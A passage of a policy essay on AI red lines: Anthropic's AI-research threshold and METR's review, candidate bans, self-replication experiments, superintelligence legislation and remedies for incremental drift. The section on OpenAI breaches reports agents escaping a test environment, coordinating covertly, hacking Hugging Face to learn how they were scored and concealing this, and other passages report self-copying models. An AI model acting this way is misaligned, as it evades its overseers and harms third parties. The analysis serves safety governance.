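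The study is more useful for its arguments than its percentages, because its sample was small and far from random. The researchers recruited partly among people who had written about self-improving AI and partly through personal recommendations, so the 20 out of 25 participants who considered the risk severe can't represent the whole field. A single author coded the themes, with Anthropic's model Claude helping to sort participants' positions.

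### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that does AI research for several years, and its changes to that threshold show how much can depend on a definition. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The lower one was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. The company later found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had this ability. Version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, referred instead to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

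Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the overall pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and said that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. The company may always have meant the overall pace, but the two readings differ greatly.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at the testing organisation METR, though she didn't work on its assessment of Anthropic. AI improves partly through better methods and partly through more training compute. Let s be the growth that comes from better methods and c the growth that comes from compute. To double the total without buying compute any faster, researchers must raise s to a new rate s′ such that

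s′ + c = 2 × (s + c), which gives s′/s = 2 + c/s.

If compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as better methods, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need compute. In her simple model, researchers' work and experiments matter equally, so researchers' work must speed up by the square of that 2-to-3 range, or about 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she guesses that the required speed-up is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated 12.

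Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, Anthropic doubled its researchers' productivity long before it came near doubling the overall pace. The amount of code a company writes is a third measure. Thomas Kwa, in a LessWrong post about Anthropic's figures, points out that faster coding can raise output only to a limit if researchers' other work is a strict bottleneck. If that other work takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double output. Someone choosing among these measures can make the same company look well past a red line or well short of it.

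The current policy, version 3.4, gives two ways to meet the threshold, which Zinner (2026) describes in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring even greater acceleration.

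Under this wording, Anthropic compares the present pace of progress with both the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect now without AI's help. Progress that AI has already sped up therefore can't become the baseline, a mistake that Google DeepMind's revision invited. The drawback is that Anthropic has to estimate the second pace, because it never occurred.

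### What METR found

In May 2026, the outside reviewer METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's case on automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. This differs from 2 only in degree,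 and the line falls between them only because the definition sets it at 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. The reviewers still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought they probably had not.

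METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

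| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast has the index risen since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What if the data are analysed in other reasonable ways? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if other developers' models are included? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

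METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. He also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

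The estimate may be stronger than the published figures suggest, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with the rate otherwise unchanged. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, which supports what many of Field and colleagues' participants expected about models kept inside companies.

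METR's experience is also a useful test of the sabotage proposal. Its staff had the company's cooperation, private data and eleven weeks on site, yet their confidence interval still ran from well below a doubling to well above it. Without that cooperation, a foreign intelligence service might detect a large fleet of AI systems working without people, but it would have little chance of telling whether a rival's research was going at 1.7 or 2.2 times the expected speed.

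### "We have met this threshold"

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, disclosed its position in securities filings. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on anything it had seen its current models do.

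The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", or seemed close to replacing the whole research staff. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the card was about one model, while the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. A prospectus is an odd place to report that a safety threshold has been met, but a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors, and it faces no comparable penalty for applying its own safety policy slowly. The legal duty may have done more than the policy to make the statement prompt and explicit.

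Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. GovAI notes that under version 3.0 the company committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Zinner describes one planned measure as an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. The two conditional promises to delay also became relevant, but neither applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

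Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model, covered in the previous section, may be partly due to the threshold. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, when he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation.

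Anthropic also faced commercial pressure to cross its own threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, the company was telling investors that it needed to cross the threshold it had set.

### Did the line work?

The threshold worked fairly well as an early warning. It gave METR a definite question to investigate and Anthropic a definite statement to make. The word "expect" was especially valuable. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, and METR's estimate was so uncertain that a company required to observe a doubling could have kept waiting for better data. Because outsiders can't check a private forecast, a company could also have used the word's vagueness to delay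 the announcement, but in this case Anthropic used it to act sooner.

By November, the threshold for AI that does AI research was no longer a red line, because Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that promise as a binary trigger. The old policy might not have led to a pause either, since Anthropic could have argued that its safeguards were adequate, but it would have had to make that argument before continuing.

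The crossing looked much as MIRI had predicted. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, Cotra judged on 6 November that it already had, and Anthropic announced the crossing on 10 November based on models it had not yet built. Nobody can identify the day when a government or a board should have acted. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly answer that they never drew their line at a doubled pace, and that a company whose models can't yet replace its researchers has not begun a recursion.

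Their line may be tested soon. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic's policy has a threshold that can be met in two ways, one of which is a model that could replace the entire research staff. The company has already met the threshold the other way, so such a model would not by itself trigger anything new.

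## Which AI red lines mark a difference of kind?

General AI ability seldom rises in sudden jumps, so the scale has few natural places to draw a line. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses as a working assumption that general ability won't make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues argue that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, developers would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

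Gradual progress helps developers, who can test their safeguards on one model and correct them before the next. Shah and colleagues also see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level, so "as capable as a person" doesn't mark a point where progress would pause. Their assumption that progress will be gradual doesn't limit its speed. They think automated research could speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to notice problems and react, even if no single step were large.

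Red lines on acts and permissions look more likely to mark a difference of kind than red lines on abilities. A company either publishes a model or doesn't, and a computer either has an internet connection or doesn't. The OECD site's article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* separates lines on how people use AI from lines on how AI systems behave. A line on use applies to people, whom a government can order and punish. A line on behaviour requires that a system never do something, even when a user tells it to, and the developer has to show in advance that it won't. The article says developers of current language models "probably" cannot do this. They often can't trace why a model acted as it did, and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. A line on behaviour can therefore be clear even though no developer can honestly promise to keep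 it.

### Six candidate lines

This table rates six proposed red lines on the five tests from the section on durable lines. The ratings are rough, and several depend on the exact wording of the line.

| Line | Yes-or-no? | Visible to others? | Hard to deny? | One deliberate act? | Close to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system copies itself without approval | Mostly | Rarely | No | Not by a person | Yes, if the copies can survive |
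| No release of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in a theft | Only for dangerous models |
| No live internet access during training | Yes | No | No | Usually | Some way before it |
| Humans control nuclear launch | Yes, for the final order | No | No | Yes | Yes, but it misses bad advice from AI |
| No AI system acts outside its authorised limits | Only if the limits are precise | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not by a person | Depends on the limit |
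| No superintelligence | No | No | No | No | Yes, perhaps too close |

Releasing weights does best on these tests. Someone has to decide to post the files for anyone to download, and the whole field knows within hours. It has trouble with the fifth test because many published models are useful and fairly harmless, so a complete ban would forbid far more than the danger requires. Banning only dangerous models would require a capability threshold, which would put the line back on a smooth scale.

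A developer can also approach the line in steps, by sharing the weights with ten partners, then with a hundred. Suppose each partner has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten partners (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63 per cent with a hundred, even though the developer hasn't published anything. The Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't include a general ban on publishing weights among its examples, and its signatories include Z.ai, a Chinese developer known for publishing them.

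Human control of nuclear launch is a simple red line to state, and a government would have to decide to give it up entirely. But no country lets its rivals inspect its command system, and the human role can shrink without such a decision. A military might first use AI to sort radar data, then to estimate whether an attack is under way, and then to recommend a response. Eventually an officer might have two minutes to confirm an order the system has prepared. The officer would still control the launch, but only in the narrow sense that it could not happen without their approval.

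To prevent this, the Global Call also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", but governments would then have to agree on which decisions are critical. In July 2026, a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Vatican went further and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. That wording could cover the advisory systems, but every government will consider its own integration careful.

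Companies have sometimes defended lines on use even when doing so was expensive. According to the Global Call's organisers, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to uphold the same limits. It probably helped that employees at any company could understand what the limits forbade, whereas few would have understood a threshold in a safety framework.

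A ban on live internet access during training is as simple as "no gas", and a developer's engineers can enforce it by removing the connection, though outsiders can't easily check that they have. The ban also covers only training, and customers routinely connect finished models to the internet. Training still matters because that is when the developer knows least about the model.

Whether an agent has acted outside its authorised limits can also be a yes-or-no matter, for example if it has permission to open only one folder. But people usually give looser instructions. If someone tells an agent to fix a fault in a program, it may be unclear whether the agent is allowed to change another team's file. And because no person commits the breach, a government can threaten only the developer that failed to prevent it.

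Scale makes this line still harder to enforce. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and overstep once in a million, they will breach the line ten times a day. No regulator will shut the company down for every breach, so the ban will give way to an acceptable rate of breaches, which can gradually rise.

### Has AI already copied itself?

In a statement issued in Beijing in March 2024 and published by IDAIS, scientists set out red lines covering self-copying, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and called for automated testing so that checks on the red lines could keep pace with AI.

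Nine months later, a team at Fudan University announced that AI had already passed the line on self-copying. The researchers gave two openly available models software for operating a computer and told them to replicate themselves. In at least half of the trials, a model started a separate working copy of itself.

The dispute that followed was mostly about what the red line meant. The Fudan team could point out that the models had planned the copying and solved the technical problems without help. Critics replied that copying files is one of the easiest things a computer does, that anyone could already download these models, and that the copying was hardly unauthorised when the researchers had asked for it. They feared a much harder feat, in which a model would take its own weights from a guarded server, find computers elsewhere, install itself and keep running while people tried to stop it.

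Both sides could find support in the wording. The Global Call, like the Beijing statement, applies the line to systems *capable* of replicating themselves without human authorisation. That ability comes in degrees, from duplicating a file in a laboratory to surviving on the open internet. Because the line is drawn at this ability and not at the act of copying, which happens at a definite time, it loses much of the clarity that made self-copying attractive as a red line.

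Current evidence is strong that AI systems can copy themselves, but much weaker that they could spread online and survive attempts to remove them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Global Call's lead organisers, wrote in 2025 that copying was possible in principle, but that the systems of the time could not do it at full scale on the internet. A forecast that the organisers cite gave late 2025 as the earliest date for AI that could replicate and spread online, and 2027 as the median. Agents have since improved at several of the necessary stages, including breaking into other people's computers. But completing the stages separately doesn't show that a model could survive for long while people tried to remove it.

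A narrower red line might forbid any copy of an AI system from running on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. A violation would be an event that investigators could look for afterwards. "Without approval" would still need a definition, because AI agents now routinely start other agents, usually under a standing permission that nobody reviews each time. A company could widen that permission a little every month and still truthfully say that a person had approved every copy.

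### Two breaches at OpenAI

Two events in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how people respond when AI systems get past different kinds of limit. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaping containment during a safety exercise and hacking Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

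METR's investigation, published in August, gives a somewhat different account. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and took the measures described earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

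The second event, in September, did much less visible harm. One of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

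| | Hugging Face break-in | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Limit crossed | Agents had to stay within an isolated test | A research model was not supposed to reach the internet |
| Known harm | Intrusion into another company's systems | None described |
| OpenAI's pause | Two weeks, some reinforcement learning | Eleven days, all training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| Lasting rule | More monitoring and a rewritten framework | No live internet access in frontier training |

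The smaller incident therefore led to the broader pause and the simpler rule. We would expect this from Schelling's argument, because "some access" is easy to tell from "none", while OpenAI had to work out what its agents had done at Hugging Face, how many had taken part and why.

Two cases can't establish that this was the reason. The July break-in came first, so by September OpenAI was already under pressure and rewriting its rules. It might have treated the same internet access as a minor fault in June. The September incident also involved a research model, and OpenAI may have been more worried about what that model could do than about which line it had crossed. The contrast is also imperfect, because the agents in July had crossed a yes-or-no line too when they entered another company's computers without permission.

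Selection bias also weakens this evidence. The public knows about the September incident largely because OpenAI stopped work and said why. If other developers have discovered that a model was online and carried on, nobody outside would have heard about it, and those cases would count against the argument. The word "limited" is also a small warning, because the next company may decide that very limited access doesn't call for a pause.

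### The Global Call and its critics

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 but did not specify any. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and predicted that they would find it hard to turn words into action. The list has since grown to more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, and the organisers have spoken to diplomats from over twenty countries.

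The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a United Nations dialogue in Geneva would define a fuller set in July. They hoped that either the General Assembly or a group of willing governments would then open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. This plan falls short of the call itself, which is for an agreement to be in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the same date.

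In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, there was no sign of such an agreement. President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the same week that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act.

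Governments have been more willing to support particular red lines than a general system. In Segerie's account of a Security Council debate in September 2025, almost every country favoured red lines of some kind. China and France both spoke against weapons that kill without human control. The United States rejected "centralized global governance", but Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. These positions concern identifiable uses, and none would require a country to stop making its models more capable.

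Segerie wrote that the call left its red lines unspecified because including a specific one "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project". He said even the core team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The organisers also left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. These choices were sensible for building a coalition, but as a result the signatories have agreed only that red lines should exist, not on any specific line.

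The organisers' own examples, which they don't formally endorse, differ a good deal in how sharp a line they draw. A ban on AI systems that pose as human without saying so is close to a yes-or-no rule. But if the ban is on AI that finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, the limit depends on two changing speeds, and a developer could cross it because the defenders had slowed down.

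The AI risk researcher David Manheim argues that AI systems have already crossed many of the commonly cited red lines. *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* (Manheim, 2026) lists these lines and how deployed systems conflict with them. Companies said they would worry when a model let a motivated non-expert do relevant weapons work faster, with less skill and fewer errors. Manheim thinks that point is "long past" for chemical weapons. He is less definite about biological weapons and accuses companies of neglecting chemical ones.

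Manheim also observes that no public measurement shows when help to novices crossed the line, and that public tests rely on substitute tasks. That makes his own claim hard to confirm, because a company can reply that answering questions differs from enabling an attack. But the missing date supports his larger complaint, because it left no clear moment at which to respond. People may also take the next line less seriously after seeing several crossed without consequences.

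Segerie answered a related objection in 2025, before Manheim's post. A critic on LessWrong could see no "schelling threshold", or focal point, in the proposed lines on AI behaviour. Segerie accepted that there was a grey area but thought people could create a threshold where none existed. He compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators might set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. He didn't mind if that figure had one zero more or one fewer, but wrote that "I care that there is a threshold".

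He is right that an arbitrary number can work, as the 150-kiloton limit did. But the comparison with nuclear power shows that a limit on risk also requires data to estimate the risk and a regulator to enforce the limit. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 for each would mean one catastrophe every 25 years on average. Engineers can estimate that risk from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and a regulator can close a reactor that doesn't meet the limit. Nobody has comparable records for an AI model that might deceive its developers or help a novice make a weapon.

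Segerie proposes that a technical body work out the detailed definitions and update them as the science improves. He has also suggested a bolder line, a ban on deploying any system that an international panel of experts judges to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. This line is defined directly by the danger, but it would depend entirely on the panel, whose members might disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand.

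### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), a summary the sponsors published on 3 September, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reports on the finished bill, including *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's, mention only systems that exceed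 human ability. The reporters may have shortened the definition, but if the sponsors dropped "match", they raised their own red line within three weeks.

The first definition has no clear threshold, with or without that word. Suppose AI exceeds human ability in 40 fields out of 100 this year, 50 next year and 60 the year after. A lawyer could argue that the range became "broad" in any of those years. The second definition describes the danger itself, but a developer couldn't safely test for it, and there might be no conclusive evidence until the catastrophe happened.

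The sponsors try to deal with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, explains that these "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, including inside a company.

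Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The article also criticizes the bill for applying criminal penalties to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

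The bill's wording largely justifies the charge. A very weak chatbot can deceive someone, and "greatly" is the only word in the research trait that leaves much room for argument, since the bill also covers systems that merely "automate" research. But the sponsors may not see this as a mistake, because they want a pause and think today's most advanced models are already dangerous. Under their summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some existing models could continue in modified form. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

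Because some of the traits have already appeared, the government would have to make companies withdraw or alter products that customers depend on. Thomas Schelling called this kind of task compellence and argued that it is harder than deterrence. The companies would dispute every definition, especially the vague phrase "could lead to."

Casar has since proposed something narrower. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A shorter bill would have fewer vague terms to dispute, but it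 would depend entirely on a line drawn at automated AI research, which has the problems described in the previous section.

Cappelletti quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the larger bill, but thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI companies, is open to a temporary pause and wants an AI agency, but he opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

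Three rival proposals in Congress would create a yes-or-no line in another way. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's version, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Releasing a model without approval is a public and deliberate act, even if the model is only slightly more capable than the last one. The regulator would still have to decide how much danger is too much, and could become a little more lenient with each application. A rule about release also leaves a company free to use an unapproved model for its own research, which the Sanders bill would forbid.

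## How can a line be protected against small steps?

A regulator that approves AI models one at a time is less likely to grow lenient if it compares each application with a fixed starting point instead of the last model it approved. Other remedies give whoever is defending the line earlier warning, or prevent them from dismissing a step as too small to matter. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and those used for AI so far mostly leave the final decision to the developer.

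### Counting from a fixed starting point

The parents in Schelling's example lose because each step becomes the standard for judging the next. Suppose a rule lets each new model be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last. A developer whose models are each 8 per cent riskier than the last will never break the rule, but after ten releases the risk will have more than doubled (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.2). A rule that capped risk at 50 per cent above its 2023 level would stop the sixth release.

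Anthropic's first safety policy had a baseline of this kind. As Karnofsky quotes it, the company would measure any added risk of catastrophe against what people could do at the time with search engines and textbooks.

A baseline gets harder to measure as time passes. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts who discussed how to estimate AI risk. They expect attackers to use AI in ways that investigators often can't see, so there will be no reliable record of how attacks go without AI. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have AI help with those who don't. Such studies are expensive, and a government would have to keep paying for them.

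Counting cumulatively also helps with the hardest version of the self-torturer's problem, in which every step carries the same small risk. If each release has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a government will accept 1 per cent in total, ten releases reach that limit. The limit is arbitrary, but the government can set it before any company stands to profit from an eleventh release.

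### A warning line ahead of the danger

In the worked example, the defender had too little left to save by the time it was sure. A warning line gives the defender notice while a response is still worthwhile. The longer the response takes, the further ahead the line should be.

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months, the safeguards against it take a year to build, and the company tests its models every three months. The warning line must then come 15 months before the danger, when the ability is less than a fifth of the dangerous level (2^(−15/6) ≈ 0.18). If progress speeds up to a doubling every three months, the ability goes from the warning line to the dangerous level in only seven and a half months. Up to three of those months may pass before the next test, leaving as little as four and a half months to build safeguards that take a year. A safety margin measured in ability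 therefore gives less time when progress accelerates. Faster progress also makes it riskier to have no margin, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) recommends testing both at the dangerous level of capability and within some margin of it. Karnofsky suggests that designers build the easier tests by starting from the hardest test they could run and looking for tasks that a model would have to manage first. A model that fails one of these tasks is probably still some way from the dangerous level.

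A warning line can cause false alarms. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can hold back useful models and lose people's trust, so that nobody listens when a real danger appears. It helps if crossing the warning line requires only a modest response, such as starting work on the safeguards, because a company then has less reason to argue about it.

### Agreeing on the test and the response beforehand

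Gekker and colleagues want people to argue about a threshold while they are designing the test, because once the results are in, everyone knows which reading would allow the release. They also want the threshold defined so clearly that experts looking at the results will agree on whether a model has passed. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this standard, since several participants had different thresholds in mind.

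Karnofsky would also decide in advance what a test result implies. If a model does well on the hardest test that is practical to run, he thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability and act accordingly. Developers could then no longer treat any remaining doubt as a reason not to act.

A test chosen two years ago may be useless today. A company could promise in advance to treat the threshold as crossed if models saturate the test and no harder one is ready. It would then have a reason to build the harder test early.

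OpenAI has adopted part of this remedy through safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, so someone has to make the argument at each of these points. But the people who write a safety case already know the test results, and they can build on the previous case by arguing that the new model is about as safe as its predecessor. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases aren't meant to cover every risk or to estimate how likely each one is.

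### Limits on the probability of harm

Some researchers would limit a system's chance of causing harm instead of its abilities. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A government could go further and forbid any system with more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing an event that large. Jackson and colleagues describe proposals in which crossing such a limit would trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

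A developer can't escape this kind of limit by rewording the description of an ability, and modest improvements count in full if together they make an attack much more likely. To apply the limit, analysts list the steps between a person's access to a model and the final harm, estimate the chance of each step from tests, past incidents and expert opinion, and combine the estimates.

The workshop's participants found problems at almost every stage. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so analysts can't check their predictions against past events the way flood insurers can. They can also estimate the risk only from scenarios they have thought of, so many of their totals are lower bounds, but a safety limit needs an upper bound.

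Most current risk models also assume that the steps are independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has five stages and a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵) if the stages are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if a single underlying skill determines success at every stage. Modelling these dependencies properly is laborious, because ten quantities have 45 pairs that might be related.

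Experts struggle to fill these gaps without data to start from. Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of experts, which is faster, but then the estimates of danger come partly from the systems being assessed.

A probability is also a smooth scale. If competent estimates for one model run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a developer can pick a favourable method and adjust it a little every year. Gekker and colleagues prefer limits on ability because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has crossed one. For now, risk models seem better suited to choosing between safeguards than to setting limits. Two risk models may produce very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

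### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that enforces its own line needs someone else to check that it does. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

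In the past, outside tests often covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what such tests miss, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

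OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce's project addresses drift that the others could miss, where a company's tests gradually stop measuring what its staff think they measure.

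OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilots as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. According to Apollo's account of the terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm.

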